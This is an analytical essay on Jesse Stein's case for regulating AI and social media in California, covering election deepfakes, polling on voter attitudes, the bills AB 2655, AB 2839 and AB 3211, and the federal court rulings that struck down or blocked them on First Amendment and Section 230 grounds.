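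There is some evidence for his long-term worry as well. The American Prospect describes people dismissing real footage as fake, including videos of a confrontation between Alex Pretti and immigration officers days before Pretti's fatal encounter with officers in Minneapolis. Once people know that fakes exist, someone caught on camera can deny a genuine recording, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend." Stein's warning that we "cannot trust our eyes on first glance" prepares voters for fakes, but it could also make such denials more believable unless voters do the checking he recommended.

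That checking is still difficult. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

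### Cars, medicines and the timing of rules

Deepfakes are one part of a broader argument that Stein made in both the 2024 interview and the 2025 panel. He argues that airlines, carmakers, food producers, drug companies and banks all accept testing and oversight because their products can hurt people, while technology companies can release a new app to millions of people within days without anyone's approval. Stein calls this "big tech exceptionalism" and thinks people from outside the industry see it more easily. Although his elementary school backed onto a car park at Apple's headquarters, he says he does not defer to the sector.

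Stein's main example in 2025 was cars. They brought great benefits and serious dangers, so governments set speed limits and required seat belts and airbags, and a federal agency sets safety standards. Stein said these rules had not stifled innovation or profits, and that California's emissions standards had pushed manufacturers to build better cars. He wants the same approach to social media and AI. He also wants to reform Section 230, the US federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, which he called a mistake from the start.

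He also wants governments to regulate AI much sooner than they regulated earlier technologies. He says the Industrial Revolution brought sweatshops and child labour, and governments took decades to respond. He sees the same pattern in social media, whose harms included a mental health crisis among teenage girls. He hoped California would not wait until 2040 or 2050 to deal with the problems of AI.

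The car example supports the first argument better than the second. Federal safety standards came in the late 1960s, about sixty years after mass production began, and by then regulators had decades of crashes to learn from. Rules written at the start have to rely more on prediction, and Stein's forecast for 2024 shows how hard it can be to get the timing right. He wanted regulators to start early and keep revising, which would help only if legislators were as willing to remove rules as to add them. Misled voters are also harder to count than crashes, and much of what Stein wants to regulate is political speech, which the First Amendment protects.

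His model for doing this is the European Union. In 2024 he described EU rules that make AI companies audit their own products for possible harm, publish what they find and reduce the risks. For example, a company whose chatbot can act as a friend or girlfriend would have to check whether the chatbot leaves users more isolated. He thought this less demanding than what drug companies already face. On a panel a year later he was more careful. He praised the way the EU brings industry, researchers and civil society together, but left open whether California should copy its policies. Ramesh Srinivasan, a UCLA professor on the same panel, agreed about the process but said that people at a recent EU meeting were unhappy about Europe's weak technology industry, and that the 27 member states were applying their policies differently.

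Stein's most specific demand was about chatbots that give voters wrong information. He gave the hypothetical example of a product that is right about elections 95 percent of the time. Its maker should hold it back for three months and fix it, he said, but no company ever does because they are all racing each other to market. When several such products are in use, he argued, their errors overlap and confuse people. His claim that companies never hold back was too strong, since Kapoor and Narayanan note that Google and OpenAI had stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the 2024 campaign. The companies kept the products on sale and switched off one use, which may be a more realistic thing to ask for.

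Mona Pasquil Rogers, who represented Meta on the panel, did not answer the 95 percent argument directly. She replied more generally that people see only the risks of platforms and overlook their benefits, such as access to information and AI tools that could help find cures for diseases. She said Meta works with election officials across the country and takes down wrong information, though it sometimes makes mistakes, and that users also have a responsibility to question what they see. She was concerned about small businesses in the Central Valley that were just starting to use AI and had not heard about many of the bills that might affect them. When Stein accused Meta of aiming weight-loss ads at girls who had deleted selfies, the moderator offered her a chance to respond, but she did not take it.

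The trade associations' side is harder to judge because Stein, who opposes them, is paraphrasing their objections. The most practical objection in Sacramento that day came from Mario Guerrero, the University of California's legislative director. He said the university supported safe AI but worried about the cost of large bills that required testing and audits overnight, and he suggested phasing in the requirements. Nobody on the panel answered him directly.

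Stein mostly discusses the risks AI poses to voters and consumers: deception in elections, inaccurate chatbots, unhealthy attachment to AI companions, scams and damage to young people's mental health. He also worries that the wealth from AI will end up in a few hands. At CITED's launch he called AI and disinformation an "existential threat", but he was talking about democracy and elections. The interview and the panel do not cover whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

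### What the Berkeley polls found

On the panel, Stein argued that regulation was good politics as well as good policy. He cited two polls by Berkeley's Institute of Governmental Studies (IGS), one of them then unpublished. The transcript dates the published poll to "fall of 2003", which must be a slip for 2023. *Broad-based, bipartisan support for state government action* (DiCamillo, 2023) reports that this poll surveyed 6,342 registered voters online from 24 to 30 October 2023. The unpublished poll surveyed 6,474 voters in June 2025, according to Wave Publication's *Three-fourths of California Black voters say democracy is ‘under attack’*. The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund paid for both.

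| What Stein said in July 2025 | What the polls found |
|---|---|
| Almost 75 percent think big tech, AI and social media threaten democracy | 84 percent were concerned about the dangers of disinformation, deepfakes and AI in the 2024 elections; 78 percent said technology companies were making political discourse worse |
| Almost 75 percent say state leaders have a responsibility to act | 73 percent |
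| Huge majorities of every party agree | 86 percent of Democrats, 69 percent of independents and others, 54 percent of Republicans |
| Voters could hardly trust Big Tech less | 4 percent trusted technology companies "a lot" and 58 percent "not at all" |

Stein was right about the main result but wrong about the parties. A bare majority of Republicans wanted the state to act, and 35 percent did not. The poll's wording probably helped his case. Pollsters asked how concerned voters were about "the dangers" of deepfakes and whether the state should "protect Californians" from them, without mentioning any cost or risk to free speech. Stein also had a connection to the 2023 results. The release quotes him several times and mentions CITED, which had launched the week before.

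A separate survey partly supports him. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in California in June and July 2025. It found that they wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems for safety, with only a small partisan divide, and that they also wanted industry to help write the guidelines.

Stein wants the Legislature to write the rules, but in the 2025 Berkeley poll only 11 percent of voters trusted it "a lot" to act in the public's interest. Another 33 percent trusted it "somewhat".

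## The election deepfake bills and the court rulings

California's 2019 law on election deepfakes bans distributing deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election, if the distributor acts with actual malice and intends to damage the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. Stein considered the law inadequate. The ban runs until 1 January 2027, according to the news organisation CalMatters.

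Stein told the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement in June 2024 that the law had the wrong target. If he posted a deepfake of President Biden and it spread widely, a case against him might last weeks or months. By the time he had to delete the post, millions of people would have seen it and other users would have turned it into new posts. He compared this to whack-a-mole and said it "just doesn't scale". The law also covers only candidates, so it would not apply to fake recordings of election officials, which worried him more.

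He wanted to require social media companies to block or label such material before it spread. He said this would work only if the law described the forbidden content precisely enough for software to find it. Nobody could check millions of posts by hand, and companies following a vague rule would take down far more than they should.

### Three bills in 2024

CITED had three bills in the Legislature that June. Stein did not give their numbers in the interview, but his descriptions match AB 2655, AB 2839 and AB 3211. In a Common Cause press release, he called the package "the most nuanced and most aggressive attempt in the United States" to protect democracy from digital threats.

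Assemblymember Marc Berman, who wrote the 2019 law, also wrote AB 2655. He introduced it in February as a permanent extension of the 2019 ban, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)*. By the summer it had become a bill about platforms, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024) shows.

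The fullest account of its final terms is the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), which the owner of the social network X filed in its challenge to the law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) sets out the terms of AB 2839. AB 3211 dealt with provenance data, which is embedded in a media file and records how, when and with what tool someone made it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) and a machine-written summary, AGORA's *California AB 3211 (Digital Content Provenance Standards)*, outline the bill.

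| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 | AB 3211 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Platforms with at least 1 million California users | Anyone who distributes election messages | Companies that provide generative AI, and large platforms |
| Which content | Realistic fakes of candidates that are likely to harm their reputation or chances, and of election officials or elected officials that are likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result | The same, plus fakes of voting machines, ballots and voting sites | Anything the AI systems produce |
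| What they must do | Remove it within 72 hours of a report, or label it in some cases | Not distribute it knowingly and with malice | AI companies embed a watermark with provenance data; platforms label what they detect |
| When | Removal from 120 days before an election, labels from six months before; for some content, until 60 days after | From 120 days before an election; until 60 days after, except for fakes of candidates | All year, from July 2026 |
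| Enforcement | Candidates, officials and government lawyers can seek court orders | Officials and anyone who receives the content can sue, and recipients can claim damages | Penalties for companies |

AB 2655 exempted satire and parody, while AB 2839 exempted them only if they were labeled. AB 2839 applied the same condition to fakes that candidates made of themselves.

Suppose that ten days before an election, someone uses an AI tool to fake a recording in which a county registrar, the official who runs elections there, seems to admit that the voting machines can be hacked. The recording is then posted on a large platform. AB 3211 would have applied first. The tool would have put an inaudible watermark in the file, and the platform would have detected it and told listeners that the recording was artificial, without waiting for a complaint. This is close to what Stein wanted, but it depends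 on the toolmaker following the law and the watermark surviving.

Under AB 2655, the platform could wait until a Californian reported the recording. It then had 36 hours to reply and 72 hours from the report to remove it if it met the definition. Staff would have to determine whether the registrar had really said the words and whether the recording was likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. If the platform left the recording up, the registrar could ask a judge to order its removal. After taking it down, the platform also had to remove any identical or very similar copies it found or heard about, which addressed Stein's complaint about reposts.

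AB 2839 applied to the person who made the recording and to others who knowingly spread it with malice. The registrar or any listener could sue them. The bill kept the approach that Stein had criticised in the 2019 law but allowed many more people to sue.

AB 2655 did not fully meet Stein's own standard either. Three days is long enough for a successful fake to reach millions of people. Software could easily handle only the search for copies, and the first decision on each fake needed human judgement. An Assembly committee had warned about the need for that judgement in an April 2024 analysis that X Corp. quotes. To apply the rule on candidates, a platform would have to know who was running, when each election was, and whether the person had actually said or done what the post showed.

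### Stein's First Amendment defence

Stein expected a free speech challenge. He argued that labelling fake content as fake raised no First Amendment concerns, because a label only tells people what they are looking at. Bans on political speech were harder to defend, and he said they must never depend on the speaker's point of view. CITED's bans applied to fakes of candidates, election officials and elected officials that were reasonably likely to deceive voters and to either affect the outcome or stop people from voting. The bans lasted only for a limited period around each election. Stein thought this was narrow enough, given the state's compelling interest in protecting elections.

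Stein said CITED was in regular contact with the ACLU, his former employer, and with the Brennan Center, and that some of these free speech advocates were shaping the bills even through their opposition. He did not describe the ACLU's objections, though his interviewer expected them to be about vague wording. The free speech group FIRE objected publicly. In *FIRE statement on California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*, Terr complained that AB 2655 made platforms censor for the state and block material that was not even defamatory.

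The Legislature passed AB 2655 and AB 2839, which both restricted speech, and Newsom signed them on 17 September 2024. AB 3211, the bill that Stein considered safest under the First Amendment, failed. The Senate moved it to the inactive file on 31 August at a senator's request, according to CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024). Stein had expected any bill passed that year to take effect in 2025, but AB 2839 applied to the 2024 presidential election, as Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) notes.

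### AB 2839 and the satirists

Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", sued the day Newsom signed the bills. In July he had published a parody advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it in a post that drew more than 100 million views, and Newsom replied that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal. The court wrote in its 2024 order that legislators enacted AB 2839 in response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes. But Stein had described CITED's bans in June, before the parody appeared.

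Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, 15 days after it became law. By his final ruling, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and California attorney Kelly Chang Rickert had joined the case, *Kohls v. Bonta*. In that ruling, issued on 29 August 2025, he held that the law violated the First Amendment and California's free speech clause (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025).

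Mendez agreed with Stein that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections and that political deepfakes put them at risk. He relied on the fake Biden call in New Hampshire and on evidence from the state's expert that deepfakes can change how people vote or discourage them from voting. That view is more confident than the research on the 2024 elections supports.

He rejected the claim that the ban was neutral. AB 2839 punished fakes that could hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in a result, but it allowed fakes that helped a candidate or increased confidence. A deepfake of a registrar admitting that the voting machines could be hacked would break the law, but one of a registrar swearing that they were perfectly secure would not. Stein had said the bans should depend on whether content was fake, but the law as passed also depended on whom the fake would harm.

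Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to protect elections. Mendez found that it had not. People could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement, and the state could pay for public education about AI. The state's expert said deepfakes spread too fast for the government to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, in which users of X add corrections to posts, and to X's chatbot Grok. Evidence that people are adopting these tools does not show that a correction would reach voters in the last ten days of a campaign, but the state had the burden of proof.

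Mendez struck down the law despite its time limits. It was broader than Stein described, since it covered fakes likely to damage a candidate's reputation even if they would not affect the outcome. Mendez also found the wording too vague. His example was an AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might win some voters and repel others. When asked whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody, the state's lawyer took no position, but according to X Corp., Newsom had announced that he had signed a bill to make the parody illegal.

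AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label, so the exemption gave the plaintiffs little help. The label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any others in it, and it would have filled the frame of Kohls's video. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". In 2024 he thought a narrower labelling rule might be lawful, and he left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio recordings. In 2025 he struck down that requirement too, because it applied to fakes that candidates made of themselves and did not cover more harmful material.

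Stein was therefore wrong to say that labels raise no First Amendment concerns, at least when the law makes speakers label their own work. But he had in mind a label that a platform would add next to a post after reading data in the file, and the AB 2839 ruling did not address labels of that kind.

Mendez suggested that a narrower law could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or limit lawsuits to candidates whom a fake had harmed. One of Stein's examples, a call in Newsom's voice telling voters that their polling place had moved, fits the first suggestion. The registrar's recording is harder to classify, because it casts doubt on the machines without giving voters false instructions.

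The final injunction protects only the three named plaintiffs from enforcement by state officials. Anyone else sued under AB 2839 would have to raise the same arguments, but could cite a ruling that the whole law is invalid.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

X Corp. and the video platform Rumble also challenged AB 2655, and Mendez decided their case on different grounds. At a hearing on 5 August 2025, he ruled that Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms, overrode AB 2655. His written judgment, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), left the free speech claims undecided.

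Section 230 forbids states to treat a platform as the publisher of what others post. Both sides accepted that X and Rumble were services the law protects and that their users had supplied the content, but they disputed whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers. Mendez held that it did, because choosing whether to take something down is a publisher's job and adding a label is similar to editing. The reporting system existed to support the removal and labeling duties, so it was invalid too. It also conflicted with a separate part of Section 230, which protects companies when they give users tools to restrict objectionable material.

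This ruling did more damage to Stein's argument than the one on AB 2839. He wanted to move the duty to the platforms, but Section 230, a federal law that only Congress can change, protects them from that duty. A tighter definition of a deepfake or a shorter time limit would not have helped. The Senate Judiciary Committee had warned before the bill passed that a Section 230 challenge was likely. In the June 2024 interview, Stein defended the bills against First Amendment objections but did not explain how they would survive a Section 230 challenge.

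Mendez also accepted some of the platforms' practical objections. AB 2655 let officials sue a company for leaving a post up, but nobody could sue it for taking too much down, so the safest course was to remove anything doubtful. X Corp. cited a clip in which JD Vance says Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ends just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". The edit is misleading even though the words are real, and it is not obvious whether the law covered it.

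The company also counted at least 866 candidates whom platforms would have to track in 2026, and Mendez adopted that figure. It includes 539 county and city clerks, who count as election officials under the law, but it allows for only two candidates per seat. The law also did not define "elected official", a term that Mendez thought could cover hundreds of thousands of people nationwide.

His injunction protected X and Rumble. Later that month the state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any other platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. That promise ends if a higher court vacates the judgment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025).

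The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025. It argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no choice about what to remove, so they are not acting as publishers when they obey it. X Corp. replies that staff would still have to judge whether each post met the definition, and that Section 230 prevents the state from replacing a publisher's choices with its own. The state also argues that platforms have only a general duty to follow the law. That argument is too broad, as X Corp. points out, because every statute creates such a duty and Section 230 would then never override one.

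Rumble and the satirists want the Ninth Circuit to consider free speech too. Their lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom argue in the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) that AB 2655 is viewpoint-based and vague, much as Mendez had found AB 2839 to be. If the state wins on Section 230, it would still have to overcome those objections. The appeal was pending in March 2026, when X Corp.'s law firm, Cahill (2026), counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers.

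### Labelling laws since 2024

The idea behind AB 3211 had more success in other bills. Two days after signing the deepfake bans, Newsom approved SB 942, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). It requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden, machine-readable marks in what their systems produce, and its requirements took effect in August 2026. It is not clear whether CITED had any part in it.

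CITED's role in the next law, AB 853, is better documented. Liebert and Harris write that CITED sponsored the bill, which Newsom signed in October 2025, but they do not mention Stein. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) says that, starting in 2027, large platforms must give users an easy way to see the provenance data in uploaded content. From 2028, cameras and other recording devices must be able to add such data to their recordings, so that people can also verify authentic footage.

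A platform that receives the fake registrar recording in 2027 will have to show users that it came from an AI tool, but only if the tool marked the file and nobody has removed the mark. Most genuine recordings will lack provenance data at first, so voters will learn very little from a missing label.

AB 853 might also face a Section 230 challenge, because Mendez treated adding labels to users' posts as a form of editing. The platforms' task is simpler this time because they pass on information already in the file and do not have to decide whether a post is false, satirical or harmful to a candidate. This is closer to the automatic rule Stein asked for in 2024, but it is unclear whether the difference would be enough to survive a Section 230 challenge.

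CITED testified in April 2026 on a follow-up bill, AB 2713, according to CalMatters' *California Initiative for Technology & Democracy*. The California Assembly's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) describes a version that would stop large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from files users download, though they could offer the data separately. CITED also stayed involved in the debate over direct restrictions, testifying in July 2025 and on 28 August 2026 on AB 502, which has the same title as AB 2839, "Elections: deceptive media in advertisements".
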